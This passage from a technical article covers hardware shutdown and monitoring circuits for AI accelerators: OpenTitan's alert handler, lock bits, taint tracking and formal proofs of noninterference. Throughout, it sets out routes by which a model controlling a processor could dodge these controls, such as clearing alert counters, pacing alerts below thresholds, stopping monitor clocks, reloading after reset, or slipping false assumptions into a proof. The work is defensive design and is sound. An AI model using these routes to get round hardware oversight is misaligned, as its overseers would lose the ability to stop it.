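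A lock preserves whatever values the registers held when it closed. OpenTitan's *dif_alert_handler.h*, the driver header for this block, tells programmers to lock the configuration early in start-up. If hostile code ran first, it could set a high threshold and lock it. A reset reopens every lock, so trusted start-up code must run first after every reset.

After a reset, all of OpenTitan's alerts are off until firmware enables them, which prevents false alarms while the chip powers up. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default, because a chip whose start-up code skipped this step would run without alerts. If an alert is left unlocked, software can change its settings and the alert handler doesn't test its line, because the handler tests only the lines of alerts that are both enabled and locked.

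### Paths that software keeps

Even with every threshold locked, software can still influence the alert handler in three ways. Each has a legitimate purpose.

**Clearing an escalation.** Software can set a class's counter back to 0, which also stops an escalation in progress. Otherwise, harmless alerts would add up, and the sixteenth would reset the chip even if software had dealt with the first fifteen. But an attacker who controls the processor can use the same command to stop the escalation.

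OpenTitan offers two settings against this. The `LOCK` bit of a class automatically disables clearing when an escalation begins, so nothing can stop the escalation after that. Until then, software can still clear the counter. With a threshold of 15, hostile code could clear the count after every tenth alert and never trigger an escalation, just as regular writes postpone the watchdog timer described earlier. Setting the register `CLR_REGWEN` to 0 disables clearing from the start, but the count can then only rise until the next reset. For an alert that should never occur, a designer can avoid both problems by setting the `LOCK` bit and a threshold of 0, so that the first alert starts an escalation that software can't stop.

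**The interrupt timeout.** In the example above, fifteen alerts would never trigger an escalation without a sixteenth. For such cases, the alert handler also has a timer that starts an escalation if software doesn't handle the interrupt in time. In another documented example, software leaves one alert unhandled for 10,000 cycles, and the same four phases follow.

This timer is off by default because its starting value of 0 means an unlimited wait. OpenTitan doesn't give a reason, but a sensible deadline depends on how quickly each product's software can respond, which the hardware designers cannot know. Firmware turns on the timer by writing a value above 0 to the timeout register, then protects the setting with that class's write-enable bit.

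The timeout detects a processor that has crashed but not one that an attacker controls. Software stops the timer by clearing the interrupt, and the hardware can't detect whether the software fixed the cause first. Only the counter helps against an attacker, and only if software cannot clear it.

**Low-power signals.** A block can't respond to a test while its clock is stopped, so stopping the clock to save power would cause a false alarm. To prevent this, the circuits that manage clocks and resets signal to the alert handler which blocks are inactive. For those blocks, the alert handler marks their tests as passed without waiting for a response and ignores their alerts.

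Software can stop the clocks of some blocks, including certain cryptographic ones, which also suspends their alerts. The alert handler's lock bits cannot prevent this, because the signals come from the clock and reset managers. The designer has to prevent it in those managers, by giving every important detector a clock and a reset that software cannot control.

The risk is often small, because a cryptographic block with no clock does nothing that needs monitoring. The danger arises when a detector can stop running while the activity it monitors continues. A monitor for an AI workload should either run on a clock that never stops or share the compute units' clock, so that stopping the monitor also stops the model.

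### From a security chip to a large accelerator

The alert handler is a reusable block with an adjustable size, and another open chip project, OpenSecura, includes the same design in its source code. The design's principles would also suit an accelerator: a broken wire causes an alarm, silence causes a response, and locked settings stay fixed until a reset. Adapting the details would take more work.

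The number of alerts is the easiest problem to solve. The alert handler supports at most 248, and a Blackwell GPU has 192 compute units by Petrie and Aarne's count, so each unit could have one alert but not two. A designer who needed more might combine alerts into groups before passing them on. Distance is a harder problem because the two wires of a pair must change within one clock period of each other (one nanosecond at 1 GHz), and they would have to cross a much larger chip. The escalation senders and receivers must also share a clock and a reset, but a large accelerator has many clock regions. The designer could keep all the receivers close to the alert handler, but each receiver would then need another protected connection to the logic it stops.

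A more basic difference is the kind of event. OpenTitan's alerts should never occur, so it makes sense to reset the chip after a few of them. A monitor that judges workloads will make mistakes. Suppose it wrongly flagged 2% of normal runs, the average for one type of attack in the ShadowScope tests. The sixteenth false alert would then arrive after about

$$\frac{16}{0.02} = 800 \text{ runs}.$$

A busy accelerator might reach the alert limit quickly, and a counter that nobody could clear would then reset the chip repeatedly. If the processor could clear the counter, so could a model that controlled the processor. One solution is to let only a trusted device outside the model's control clear it. Another is for the hardware to clear it at fixed intervals, so that only a burst of alerts triggers a response. A model could then spread out its activity to stay below the limit, but it could not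 change the limit.

Accelerators also need a different response from security chips. A reset returns a security chip to trusted start-up code, but on a GPU it stops the workload, which an agent that controls the host could load again a moment later. An accelerator's last escalation signal should therefore go to a shutdown circuit that keeps its state through a reset, or to a rate limiter that starts at its strictest level.

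Finally, lock bits need trusted code that runs before the model has any influence. OpenTitan has its own start-up firmware for this purpose. On a recent NVIDIA GPU, signed firmware could set and lock the thresholds. Their values would have to be part of the signed firmware or of the chip itself, because if the firmware accepted them from the driver, the lock would protect values that the model had chosen.

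## Tracking influence through a design with taint bits

An engineer can check a lock bit by reading it in a dozen lines of RTL. On a whole chip, a model-controlled signal may pass through thousands of gates and registers before it reaches a threshold or an alarm wire, too many to trace by eye. A taint-tracking tool automates the search by giving every signal an extra bit, its taint, which is 1 if the model may have influenced the signal's current value. The engineer taints the model-controlled signals, leaves all other inputs untainted, runs the design in a simulator and checks whether a protected signal ever becomes tainted.

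The tool adds this logic to a test copy of the design. The manufacturer builds the original, so tracking slows simulation but takes up no space on the chip.

### The rule for a single gate

Take an AND gate, $y = a \cdot b$. In the formulas below, a dot means AND, a plus sign means OR, a bar means NOT, and $a_t$ is the taint of $a$. The crude rule taints the output whenever either input is tainted:

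$$y_t = a_t + b_t.$$

This rule ignores what the gate does. If $a$ is trusted and equal to 0, the output is 0 whatever the model puts on $b$. Tiwari, Wassel and colleagues (2009), in *Complete Information Flow Tracking from the Gates Up*, derived an exact rule from the gate's truth table. For each combination of values and taints, they hold the untainted inputs fixed, try every value of the tainted ones, and taint the output if it changes. For an AND gate, the sixteen combinations simplify to

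$$y_t = a_t \cdot b_t + a_t \cdot b + a \cdot b_t.$$

With a trusted $a$ and a tainted $b$, the two rules give these results:

| $a$ | $b$ | $y$ | Output under the crude rule | Output under the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Tainted | Untainted |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Tainted | Untainted |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Tainted | Tainted |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Tainted | Tainted |

An output is tainted if the model could have changed it, whether or not it did. In the third row, the output is 0 but still tainted, because it would have been 1 if the model had set $b$ to 1.

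For an OR gate the roles of 0 and 1 are reversed, since a trusted 1 fixes the output. CIRCT's *Instrumenting a Verilog Design with CellIFT*, a guide to an open-source set of chip-design tools, lists the exact rule:

$$y_t = a_t \cdot b_t + a_t \cdot \bar{b} + \bar{a} \cdot b_t.$$

A NOT gate passes on the taint of its input unchanged.

### A shutdown circuit, gate by gate

The following circuit stops a chip if an operator raises `ext_halt` or a monitoring circuit raises `alarm`. Software can cancel the alarm's stop with `clear`, unless a lock bit is set:

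```
assign c    = clear & ~lock;
assign halt = ext_halt | (alarm & ~c);
```

Suppose that only `clear` is model-controlled. The workload also affects `alarm`, but the designer has endorsed that path, so `alarm` starts untainted. To track the influence of `clear`, the tool attaches a rule to each gate and connects the rules in the same way as the gates. Because most of the taints are 0, the exact rules become short. With $p$ for the output of the gate that combines `alarm` and NOT `c`:

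$$c_t = \overline{\text{lock}}, \qquad p_t = \text{alarm} \cdot c_t, \qquad \text{halt}_t = \overline{\text{ext\_halt}} \cdot p_t.$$

Putting the three together gives

$$\text{halt}_t = \overline{\text{ext\_halt}} \cdot \text{alarm} \cdot \overline{\text{lock}}.$$

The crude rules give $\text{halt}_t = 1$ in every case, because a chain of wires leads from `clear` to `halt`. Here are the cases side by side:

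| `lock` | `alarm` | `ext_halt` | Crude | Exact | Effect of `clear` on `halt` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | None, because `c` stays at 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | None, because there is no alarm to cancel |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None, because the operator's stop holds |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Cancels the stop |

The crude rules report a flow in all eight settings of the three trusted inputs, but the flow is real in only one, when the lock is open, an alarm is raised and the operator has not ordered a stop. In that setting, the chip halts if `clear` is 0, which makes `c` 0, and keeps running if `clear` is 1, which makes `c` 1. The flow cannot occur when the lock is closed, and even with the lock open, the model cannot affect a stop that the operator has ordered.

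The engineer can turn these results into assertions that the simulator checks on every clock tick:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) lock     |-> !halt_t);
assert property (@(posedge clk) ext_halt |-> !halt_t);
```

The second assertion also helps with a problem from earlier. Plain noninterference rejects both $T$ OR $M$ and $T$ AND $M$, although the model can block a stop only through the AND gate. A taint bit doesn't record whether the model could cause a stop or prevent one, but an engineer can check it only at the moments when the trusted inputs demand a stop. With $T = 1$, the exact rules leave the output of the OR gate untainted and taint the output of the AND gate. The crude rules taint both, so they can't tell the safe circuit from the dangerous one. (An ordinary functional test still has to confirm that `halt` is actually 1 at those moments.)

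### From one clock cycle to the next

A register stores its input's taint together with its value. If $d$ is the input and $q$ the output, then

$$q_t(k+1) = d_t(k).$$

This rule carries taint across clock cycles, so a write by the model can taint a protected signal a million cycles later. It also makes crude rules much worse, because most registers feed back into themselves.

The lock bit itself is such a register. If $w$ is 1 when someone writes a 1 to the lock's address, then the next value of `lock` is `lock` OR $w$, as long as nobody resets the chip. Suppose that trusted start-up code closes the lock in cycle 0 and the model takes over in cycle 2:

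| Cycle | $w$ | $w_t$ | `lock` | Taint of `lock`, crude | Taint of `lock`, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In cycle 3 the crude rule taints the lock permanently. Under the exact rule, the lock stays untainted however often the model writes to it, because a trusted 1 already fixes the result. If the start-up code had not closed the lock, the exact rule would have correctly tainted it in cycle 3, because the model's write would then determine whether the lock closes.

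Exact rules also let a signal lose its taint. Tiwari and colleagues give the example of a one-bit counter that changes value on every cycle and returns to 0 on a reset. A tainted counter stays tainted under the crude rule because each value depends on the previous one, but under the exact rule a trusted reset forces it to a trusted 0. If a reset could not clear taint, one tainted cycle would make every later result from a watchdog or an alarm counter useless.

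### Missed flows and false ones

On the run that it examines, taint tracking does not miss a flow. The argument takes a few steps. Call the simulated run A, and let B be any other run that starts from the same state and has the same trusted inputs, but different values on the model-controlled inputs. Every signal that differs between A and B is tainted in A:

1. Among the inputs, only the model-controlled ones can differ, and the engineer has tainted all of those.
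2. At a gate, any inputs that differ are tainted. The exact rule tries every value of the tainted inputs, including the values they have in B. If the output differs in B, the rule taints it.
3. A register passes both the value and the taint to the next cycle, where the same reasoning applies.

So if the model could have changed `halt` by behaving differently, `halt` is tainted in run A, and the engineer doesn't need to find or simulate run B. The crude rule gives the same assurance, because it taints a signal whenever the exact rule does.

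The reverse does not hold, because a signal can become tainted although no run B exists. Crude rules cause many of these false positives, but exact gate rules can cause them too. Fan and colleagues give a small example:

$$a = c \cdot d, \qquad b = \bar{c} \cdot d, \qquad y = a \cdot b.$$

Since $a$ needs $c = 1$ and $b$ needs $c = 0$, they are never both 1, and $y$ is always 0. Now let the model control $c$, and take a run with $c = 0$ and a trusted $d = 1$. Then $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and both are tainted, because each would change if $c$ changed. With both inputs tainted, the exact rule for the last gate taints $y$, because it allows for $a = b = 1$, which the rest of the circuit rules out.

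This happens because $c$ branches and the branches later rejoin, which engineers call reconvergent fanout. In the shutdown circuit above, each input enters at only one place, so combining the gate rules gives an exact answer for the whole circuit. Large designs contain many branches that rejoin. A tool could remove these false positives by deriving one rule for the whole circuit, but for the prototype processor of Tiwari and colleagues, which had 769 bits of state, the table would need about $2^{769}$ rows. Hu and colleagues report a proof that generating exact tracking logic is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

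False positives take time to check, and a long list of them can hide a real flow. Exact taints can miss a real flow because they depend on the values in the run. If every test closes the lock before the model starts, `halt` never becomes tainted, and the engineer learns nothing about a chip on which the lock stays open. Crude taints don't depend on the values, so if they never reach `halt` in a run long enough for taint to pass through every register, no chain of wires leads there and no other run could give a different result. It therefore makes sense to start with the crude rules and use exact ones only where the crude rules report a flow.

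### From gates to cells

Tiwari and colleagues called their method gate-level information flow tracking, or GLIFT. They originally wanted to build the tracking logic into a processor and run it permanently, but later researchers mostly used the method to test designs before manufacture. At gate level, the method needs rules for only a few kinds of gate, and every influence takes the same form, including the influence of a condition. In `if (clear) flag <= 0`, for example, `clear` affects `flag` even though its value is never copied there.

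Tracking taint at gate level makes the design larger, since a tool must first translate the RTL into gates. According to Hu and colleagues, simulation and verification at gate level typically run one or two orders of magnitude slower than at RTL.

Ardeshiricham, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Register Transfer Level Information Flow Tracking for Provably Secure Hardware Design*, moved the rules up to the RTL itself. Their tool, RTLIFT, treats an operation such as an addition or an `if` statement as one unit with its own rule. This removes some false positives as well as some work. Consider a multiplexer, a switch that outputs $a$ when a selection signal $s$ is 0 and $b$ when $s$ is 1. In gates, it is

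$$y = a \cdot \bar{s} + b \cdot s.$$

If the model controls $s$ but $a$ and $b$ are both a trusted 1, the output is 1 either way. GLIFT still taints it, because $s$ branches and meets itself at the OR gate. The rule for the multiplexer as a unit is

$$y_t = (s\ ?\ b_t : a_t) + s_t \cdot \big(a_t + b_t + (a \oplus b)\big),$$

where the first term is the taint of the selected input and $a \oplus b$ is 1 if the two values differ. Here they are equal and untainted, so $y_t = 0$.

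Ardeshiricham and colleagues compared GLIFT and RTLIFT on about a million random inputs per circuit. For a 16-way selection circuit, GLIFT tainted about 15% more outputs than RTLIFT. For a 16-bit multiplier, it tainted only 1.2% more but needed 3.7 times as much tracking logic. The paper reports 36.6% for the multiplier because it divides the extra taints by the number of simulations rather than by the number of tainted outputs. The selection circuit is more relevant to safety circuits, which do little arithmetic but often choose between values.

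They also tested a shared bus, with one device's request signal as the source and another device's acknowledgement as the sink. This resembles the problem of the stop command waiting behind the model's traffic. When the devices took turns on demand, both the crude and the exact rules correctly reported a flow, because one device's requests delayed the other's. When each device had a fixed time slot, even the crude rules proved that there was none. The third design gave two groups of devices fixed time slots, and devices took turns within each group. The crude rules falsely reported a flow between the groups, which only the exact rules could rule out. A designer who used only the crude rules might have redesigned a circuit that was already safe.

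*CellIFT* (Solt, Gras and Razavi, 2022) adds taint logic at a level between gates and RTL statements. Chip-design tools already break RTL into cells, which are standard operations such as an adder or a multiplexer. The number of cell types is limited, so a tool with a rule for each type can handle any design. CellIFT added taint logic to five processor designs, including one complete system on a chip. The only earlier tool that could in principle cover any design failed on two of them. CellIFT's simulations ran 21 to 61 times faster than the previous state of the art, with no loss of precision.

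CIRCT, which includes a version of CellIFT, has exact rules for logic gates, addition, subtraction, multiplexers and comparisons. The comparison rule matters most for a monitor with a threshold. It sets the tainted bits of a number first to all 0s and then to all 1s, and taints the result if the two comparisons give different results. Suppose a trusted part of the chip has fixed the upper two bits of a four-bit count at 01 and the model controls the lower two, so the count lies between 4 and 7. A test for "at least 8" fails at both 4 and 7, so its result stays untainted, but a test for "at least 6" fails at 4 and succeeds at 7, so its result is tainted.

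For multiplication, division and some shifts, CIRCT falls back on the crude rule. An accelerator consists largely of multipliers, but the rule's imprecision matters less there because multipliers handle the model's data and their outputs are model-controlled anyway. Memories may be a bigger obstacle. *HybriDIFT*, a later tool, is motivated by the high overhead of adding taint logic to deep memories, and a GPU has large caches and a fast memory in every compute unit.

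### CEGAR-T: exact rules only where they matter

Applying exact rules to every cell slows simulation enough to limit testing. On Mega-BOOM, a large open-source processor core with 136,000 cells, CellIFT increased the size of the simulated design by a factor of 5.81 and made simulation 143.72 times slower. A test suite that normally took one hour would take about six days. Crude rules take little computation to simulate but produce so many false positives that checking them takes even longer.

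In September 2026, Fan and colleagues asked where in a design the precision is actually needed. Their tool, CEGAR-T, takes its name from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established technique that starts with a rough description of a system and improves it only where it gives a wrong answer. It works in a loop:

1. Put a crude rule on every cell and simulate random tests until the sink becomes tainted.
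2. Repeat the same test with exact rules. If the sink stays untainted, the report was false. If not, ask a solver for a second run with the same trusted inputs and a different value at the sink. If there is no such run, the report was also false.
3. For a false report, list the cells whose outputs were tainted under the current rules and untainted under the exact ones.
4. Find the smallest set of those cells whose improvement would remove the taint from the sink.
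5. Improve their rules just enough to handle the pattern of taints that occurred, and return to the tests.

The shutdown circuit shows how the loop chooses. Start with crude rules and a run in which `lock` and `alarm` are 1 and `ext_halt` is 0. All three gates become tainted and the report is false. An exact rule on the alarm gate would not help, because with `alarm` at 1 that gate correctly passes on whatever taint it receives. The same goes for the OR gate. The error begins at the first gate, and correcting it there clears the other two. With $n$ for NOT `lock`, the tool would replace $\text{clear}_t + n_t$ by

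$$c_t = n_t + \text{clear}_t \cdot n.$$

This rule is exact as long as only `clear` is tainted, and it needs less logic than the full rule. If `lock` became tainted later, the rule might report influence that doesn't exist, but it would not miss any that does. Later tests with the lock open would reveal the imprecision of the crude rules on the other two gates in the same way.

For step 4, Fan and colleagues wrote two versions. One analyzes all the cycles of a test together and finds the smallest set of cells for that test. The other works forward one cycle at a time and removes false taint from the registers before it can spread. The first version improved fewer cells but exceeded a 12-hour limit on the three largest designs, while the second finished on all of them.

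The tests covered six open-source designs: the simple cores Ibex and Rocket, and four sizes of BOOM, which reorders instructions to run faster. The source was the data in the processor's registers, and the sink was the signal that an instruction has finished. Taint at the sink would mean that secret data could affect how long a program takes. The tests used only instructions that should take the same time whatever the data.

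CEGAR-T first improved its rules on up to 60,000 random tests of 20 instructions each. It then froze them and ran 200,000 tests of 50 instructions. On Mega-BOOM, the cycle-by-cycle version went through the loop 19 times and improved 751 cells, about 0.6% of the design. The table compares the overheads with a design that has no taint logic (geometric means over the six cores):

| Method | Size | Simulation time |
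|---|---|---|
| Crude rules, with a check of every report | – | 67.17× |
| CellIFT | 5.64× | 34.65× |
| CellIFT with one taint bit per word | 4.99× | 6.16× |
| CEGAR-T, cycle by cycle | 1.42× | 1.79× |

A one-hour test suite would take almost 35 hours with CellIFT and 1 hour 47 minutes with CEGAR-T. CellIFT tracks every bit separately, while CEGAR-T keeps one taint bit for a whole word, such as a 32-bit number. Using one taint bit per word reduced the time by a factor of 5.6, and the loop's selective precision reduced it by a further factor of 3.4.

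After the rules were frozen, the cycle-by-cycle version gave at most two false reports per core in 200,000 tests, and the checks in step 2 identified them as false. None of these tests found a real leak. When Fan and colleagues allowed instructions whose timing depends on the data, the tool found real leaks while it was still improving its rules, so the lower-overhead logic can detect them.

In a case study of the smallest BOOM, nearly all the improved cells were multiplexers. A crude rule lets taint through from the input that a multiplexer did not select, so a single tainted entry in a large tree of multiplexers taints everything read from it.

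No one has tested whether the gains would carry over to a shutdown circuit. The experiments covered only timing leaks in single processor cores, without their memories, and the biggest core is far smaller than a data-centre GPU. Fan and colleagues expect similar savings for other properties, because a sink is usually small compared with the design and only the logic near it needs precision. A `halt` signal fits that description, but the source would be different because the model controls most of an accelerator chip. Taint would therefore reach the safety circuits from many directions at once.

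Tracking whole words would also cause trouble in control registers, which often pack unrelated bits together. If `clear` and `lock` were two bits of the same register, they would share one taint bit. The tool would then treat the lock as tainted and report a flow to `halt` even with the lock closed. Fan and colleagues name packed fields as a weakness of their approach, although they did not encounter it in their tests. A designer could avoid the problem by tracking these few registers bit by bit.

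Faster simulation allows more tests, but each test covers only the behaviour it exercises. The 200,000 tests of 50 instructions total 10 million instructions per core, which a 1 GHz processor completing one instruction per cycle would execute in a hundredth of a second. A model looking for a way past a shutdown circuit could run for months, and it would choose its inputs more carefully than a random generator does.

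## Proving the absence of a flow in every run

A simulation with taint bits can find a flow only in the runs that the engineer tries, whereas a proof covers every run, including input sequences that nobody thought to test. Engineers can look for such a proof with a model checker, where "model" means the mathematical description of the circuit, not an AI model. Given a circuit and a property, the model checker searches for either a proof that the property holds in every state the circuit can reach or a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs that violates the property. It may run out of time before finding either.

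Other checks can miss a flow, as happened with Ibex, the processor core in OpenTitan. Ibex has a mode in which the running time of an instruction should not depend on the data. Its developers had already verified the core extensively, but Deutschmann, Müller and colleagues (2023) found an exception, described in *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware*. If the address of a memory access is misaligned, the core sends a different number of memory requests, even with the mode switched on.

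### Two copies of one circuit

Noninterference compares two runs, but a model checker normally examines one run at a time. The two-copy check mentioned earlier solves this by building the circuit twice. Both copies receive the same trusted inputs, but their model-controlled inputs can differ, and the checker must prove that their protected outputs are always equal.

This method avoids the false positives of taint tracking. In the small circuit by Fan and colleagues described in the previous section, exact taint rules report a flow to an output that is always 0. With two copies of that circuit, both outputs are 0, so this method reports no flow.

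Here is a stop signal with one lock bit. The operator's order, `trip`, is trusted. The model controls `clear`, which cancels a stop while the lock is open, and `set`, which closes the lock:

```
module stopper(input clk, trip, clear, set);
  reg lock, stop;
  always @(posedge clk) begin
    lock <= lock | set;
    stop <= trip | (stop & ~(clear & ~lock));
  end
endmodule
```

The doubled version needs three more lines:

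```
stopper A(clk, trip, clear_a, set_a);
stopper B(clk, trip, clear_b, set_b);
assert property (@(posedge clk) A.stop == B.stop);
```

If the locks may start open, the checker quickly finds a counterexample in which both copies start with `stop` at 1 and `lock` at 0, and `trip` is 0. Copy A receives a `clear` and copy B does not. One tick later, `stop` is 0 in A and 1 in B. This flow is real if the model can act before the lock closes.

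The property can hold only in runs that begin after trusted start-up code has closed the lock. The engineer has to state this as an assumption about the starting state:

```
initial assume (A.lock && B.lock && A.stop == B.stop);
```

Now the outputs stay equal. A closed lock stays closed, because `lock | set` is 1 whatever the model does. With the lock closed, `clear` has no effect, so the next value of `stop` is `trip | stop`, which is the same in both copies.

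The assumption needs its own proof. For simplicity this circuit has no reset, but on a real chip a reset would reopen the lock. The engineer would then have to show that start-up code always closes it before the model gains control. *Sockeye* (2025), a tool for checking how software configures a chip, splits this kind of proof into a base case and a step case. The base case starts from an arbitrary state, runs the set-up code and checks that the required condition holds afterwards. The step case starts from any state that satisfies the condition and checks that one step preserves it.

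### What the model checker looks for

To prove the property, the checker looks for an inductive invariant. This is a condition that is true in every permitted starting state, remains true after every possible step, and implies that the outputs are equal. For the stop circuit, one such condition is

$$\text{lock}_A = 1, \quad \text{lock}_B = 1, \quad \text{stop}_A = \text{stop}_B.$$

The two copies together have four state bits and therefore 16 states, only two of which satisfy the condition. The five input bits give 32 combinations, so checking $2 \times 32 = 64$ steps is enough to cover runs of any length.

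The condition must include more than equality of the outputs. The outputs are equal in the state where both copies have stopped and both locks are open, but they can differ one tick later. Much of the difficulty of a proof is finding the extra facts, such as "the lock is closed", that ensure that if the condition holds at one tick, it also holds at the next.

A widely used algorithm called IC3, or PDR, finds these facts by working backwards from failures. In the stop circuit, it might begin with a state in which `stop` is 1 in A and 0 in B, and use a solver to find a state that leads there in one step. The solver finds one in which B's lock is open. The algorithm then checks whether B's lock can be open one step after a permitted start. It can't, so the algorithm excludes every state with B's lock open at that step, not just the one the solver found. It keeps adding such facts until they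 form a condition that every step preserves.

Two copies make this search harder. A circuit with $n$ state bits has up to $2^n$ states, but a pair has up to $2^{2n}$. A general-purpose checker also has to derive how the copies relate, because it treats the pair as one large circuit and `A.stop` and `B.stop` as unrelated signals. After proving that B's lock stays closed, it will probably repeat the work for A. Proving that two 32-bit registers are equal takes at least 64 separate facts, since each bit can differ in two ways.

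A checker that runs out of time may still produce a *bounded proof* that the outputs cannot differ in the first $n$ cycles. Unlike a simulation, this proof covers every possible input during those cycles, but a model could wait until cycle $n+1$. At 1.02 GHz, the clock speed of a processor design in *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026), a bound of 103 cycles covers about a tenth of a microsecond. The example escalation in OpenTitan takes 111,000 cycles to reach its last phase.

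A bounded proof becomes a full one if $n$ is large enough for the circuit to reach every reachable state. Deutschmann and colleagues write that this can easily take thousands of cycles, while tools may manage only a few cycles of a large industrial design. Their method instead starts both copies in an arbitrary state and checks a single cycle. The starting states then include any state a model could create after months of running, but also many that the circuit can never reach, which can cause false counterexamples. The engineer excludes these unreachable states by adding invariants, which the checker must also prove.

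On the BOOM processor core, proofs that followed the data through several cycles sometimes took more than 20 hours, while the single-cycle proofs took about five seconds. The team excluded branches, division and some other operations from the proofs because their timing depends on the data, and it did not examine memory accesses.

### Faster proofs

Two papers from 2026 modify IC3 to take advantage of the two copies. When *SecIC3* (Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues, January 2026) proves a fact about one copy, it adds the mirror-image fact for the other. It also gives each pair of corresponding registers an extra bit that is 1 if they differ. For a 32-bit register, proving that this bit is never 1 replaces proving the 64 separate facts.

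They tested SecIC3 on ten open-source designs, with a limit of one hour per proof. The baselines were ABC-PDR, a widely used version of IC3, and rIC3, which won the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition. This table gives the best result from either tool for six of the designs. The sizes include both copies:

| Design | Register bits | Gates | Best baseline | Best with SecIC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
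| Greatest common divisor | 38 | 836 | 7.1 s | 0.8 s |
| Cache | 718 | 5,630 | 970 s | 44 s |
| Secure enclave | 2,866 | 1,199,964 | 92 s | 1.9 s |
| Rocket processor | 9,026 | 123,774 | 4.0 s | 1.8 s |
| Floating-point divider | 836 | 9,531 | Bounded, 62 cycles | Bounded, 103 cycles |
| Floating-point multiplier | 512 | 18,128 | Bounded, 14 cycles | Bounded, 15 cycles |

SecIC3 fully proved eight of the ten designs, between 2.0 and 49.3 times faster than the best baseline. These figures compare the best of many configurations, and no single configuration was best on every design. Some performed worse than the unmodified tool. With ABC-PDR, two configurations failed to prove the cache within an hour, while unmodified ABC-PDR took 24 minutes.

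A circuit's size is a poor predictor of how hard the proof will be. The unmodified tools completed the proof for Rocket in seconds, but no version could complete it for a floating-point multiplier with far fewer register bits. This is encouraging for shutdown circuits, which consist mostly of counters, comparisons and locks.

Tan and colleagues tested whether data can affect timing in the ten designs, all of which fail if their inputs are unrestricted. They therefore limited the inputs, for example by allowing no branch instructions on the Sodor processor. An engineer can't assume that a model will avoid certain instructions, so a stop signal has to satisfy the property with no restrictions on the inputs the model controls.

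*Guarded Equivalence Predicates for Scalable Formal Hardware Information-Flow Verification* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) addresses registers whose two copies have to agree only some of the time. For example, a bus register might hold an operator's command in one phase and the model's data in another. Its two copies agree during the command phase, but not in every phase. The control condition, here the phase, is called a guard. The method takes possible guards from the checker's failed attempts, has the checker try to prove the equality under each one, and discards the guards for which the proof fails.

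The team tested guards on SecIC3's ten designs and two more chosen to stress this kind of relation, with a 30-minute limit. With guards, rIC3 fully proved the floating-point divider in 34 seconds and one of the two extra designs in 61 seconds. Neither the unmodified tools nor the team's reproduction of SecIC3 could prove these. On other designs, the best guarded configuration was up to 10.8 times faster than the best SecIC3 result.

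Guards also had drawbacks. Only one of the seven guarded configurations in the results proved the extra design on each tool. The floating-point multiplier remained unproved. rIC3 took 8 seconds on Rocket without guards and 123 to 227 seconds with them, except in one guarded configuration that timed out.

The same experiments raise doubts about SecIC3's largest speedup. Tan and colleagues reported that unmodified ABC-PDR could not finish the proof for the secure enclave within an hour. Dai and colleagues finished it in 2.4 seconds with unmodified ABC-PDR and 2.1 seconds with SecIC3. A difference in how the teams converted the design into gates might explain this gap, but a faster computer cannot. The 49.3-fold speedup appears to come from this design, so it may largely reflect a weak baseline.

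### Intermediate facts from a language model

Engineers who understand a design can often tell a checker which facts it needs. *SLED-IFV* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) gave this job to a language model, Claude Opus 4.7. The model can propose a relation between the copies, such as that their counters are equal. It can also propose replacing a complicated block with a summary, a simpler stand-in that may output anything consistent with a stated law. For example, some cryptographic circuits split a secret into random-looking shares, and the law may require only that the shares combine to the right value.

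The team tested nine designs, with unmodified ABC-PDR as the baseline. The largest speedup was 603-fold, from 1,224 seconds to 2, on a circuit derived from OpenTitan. The smallest was 3.7-fold, on the small processor PicoRV32. Unmodified ABC-PDR could not complete the proofs for two designs, one based on Ibex and the other a small cipher, within 12 hours. With the proposals, those proofs took 56 and 14 seconds.

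These times exclude the language model's running time, which is about 25 seconds per attempt, usually for one to four attempts. That addition is negligible in a 12-hour proof but matters in a short one. ABC-PDR proved one multiplier in 39 seconds by itself and in less than one second with the proposals. A single attempt would raise the second time to about 26 seconds and reduce the speedup from 47-fold to 1.5-fold. The paper does not compare its method with SecIC3 or guards, so it is unclear which would be fastest on the same designs.

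The language model chose the wrong target in three of the nine designs on its first attempt, then corrected all three after feedback. Such mistakes slow the work, but they cannot by themselves produce a false proof, because the checker verifies every proposal. If the language model proposes that both locks in the stop circuit above are always closed, the checker has to prove this as well as the equality of the outputs. If it proposes that `clear_a` and `clear_b` are always equal, the checker immediately finds a counterexample, because those inputs can take any value.

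Summaries are safe for a similar reason. The checker must first prove that the real block obeys the law, so the stand-in can do everything the real block can, and perhaps more. If the protected outputs stay equal with the stand-in, they also stay equal with the real block. A law that is too loose may cause a false counterexample, and the language model then has to try again.

This protection would fail if a proposal could add assumptions. For example, almost any circuit would pass if the proof assumed that both copies start in the same state and always receive the same model-controlled inputs. A controlling program therefore rejects new assumptions and changes to the property. It also runs each proof set-up on a version of the circuit with a deliberate leak, and accepts the proof only if the checker finds the leak.

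These safeguards worked against ordinary mistakes, but the experiments did not include a language model that was trying to get a false proof accepted. The language model also writes the leaky version for the test. An engineer using this method on a shutdown circuit should write those tests independently, because the language model could be the kind that the circuit has to stop.

### Labels in the hardware language

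Some hardware languages remove the need to find an invariant. The designer gives each signal a security label as part of its type, and the compiler rejects any code that could let a less trusted signal influence a more trusted one. The check covers every run because it depends on the code rather than on particular input values.

Jiang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Designing Secure Cryptographic Accelerators with Information Flow Enforcement*, used one such language, ChiselFlow, for an accelerator that encrypts data with the AES standard. Several users share it, and each has a level of confidentiality and a level of trust. The team stated six policies:

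1. A user cannot read a key above their confidentiality level.
2. A less trusted user cannot change a protected key.
3. A less trusted user cannot encrypt or decrypt with a classified key.
4. A user cannot read unencrypted data above their confidentiality level.
5. A user cannot change data beyond their authority.
6. Anyone can read the configuration registers, but only the supervisor can change them.

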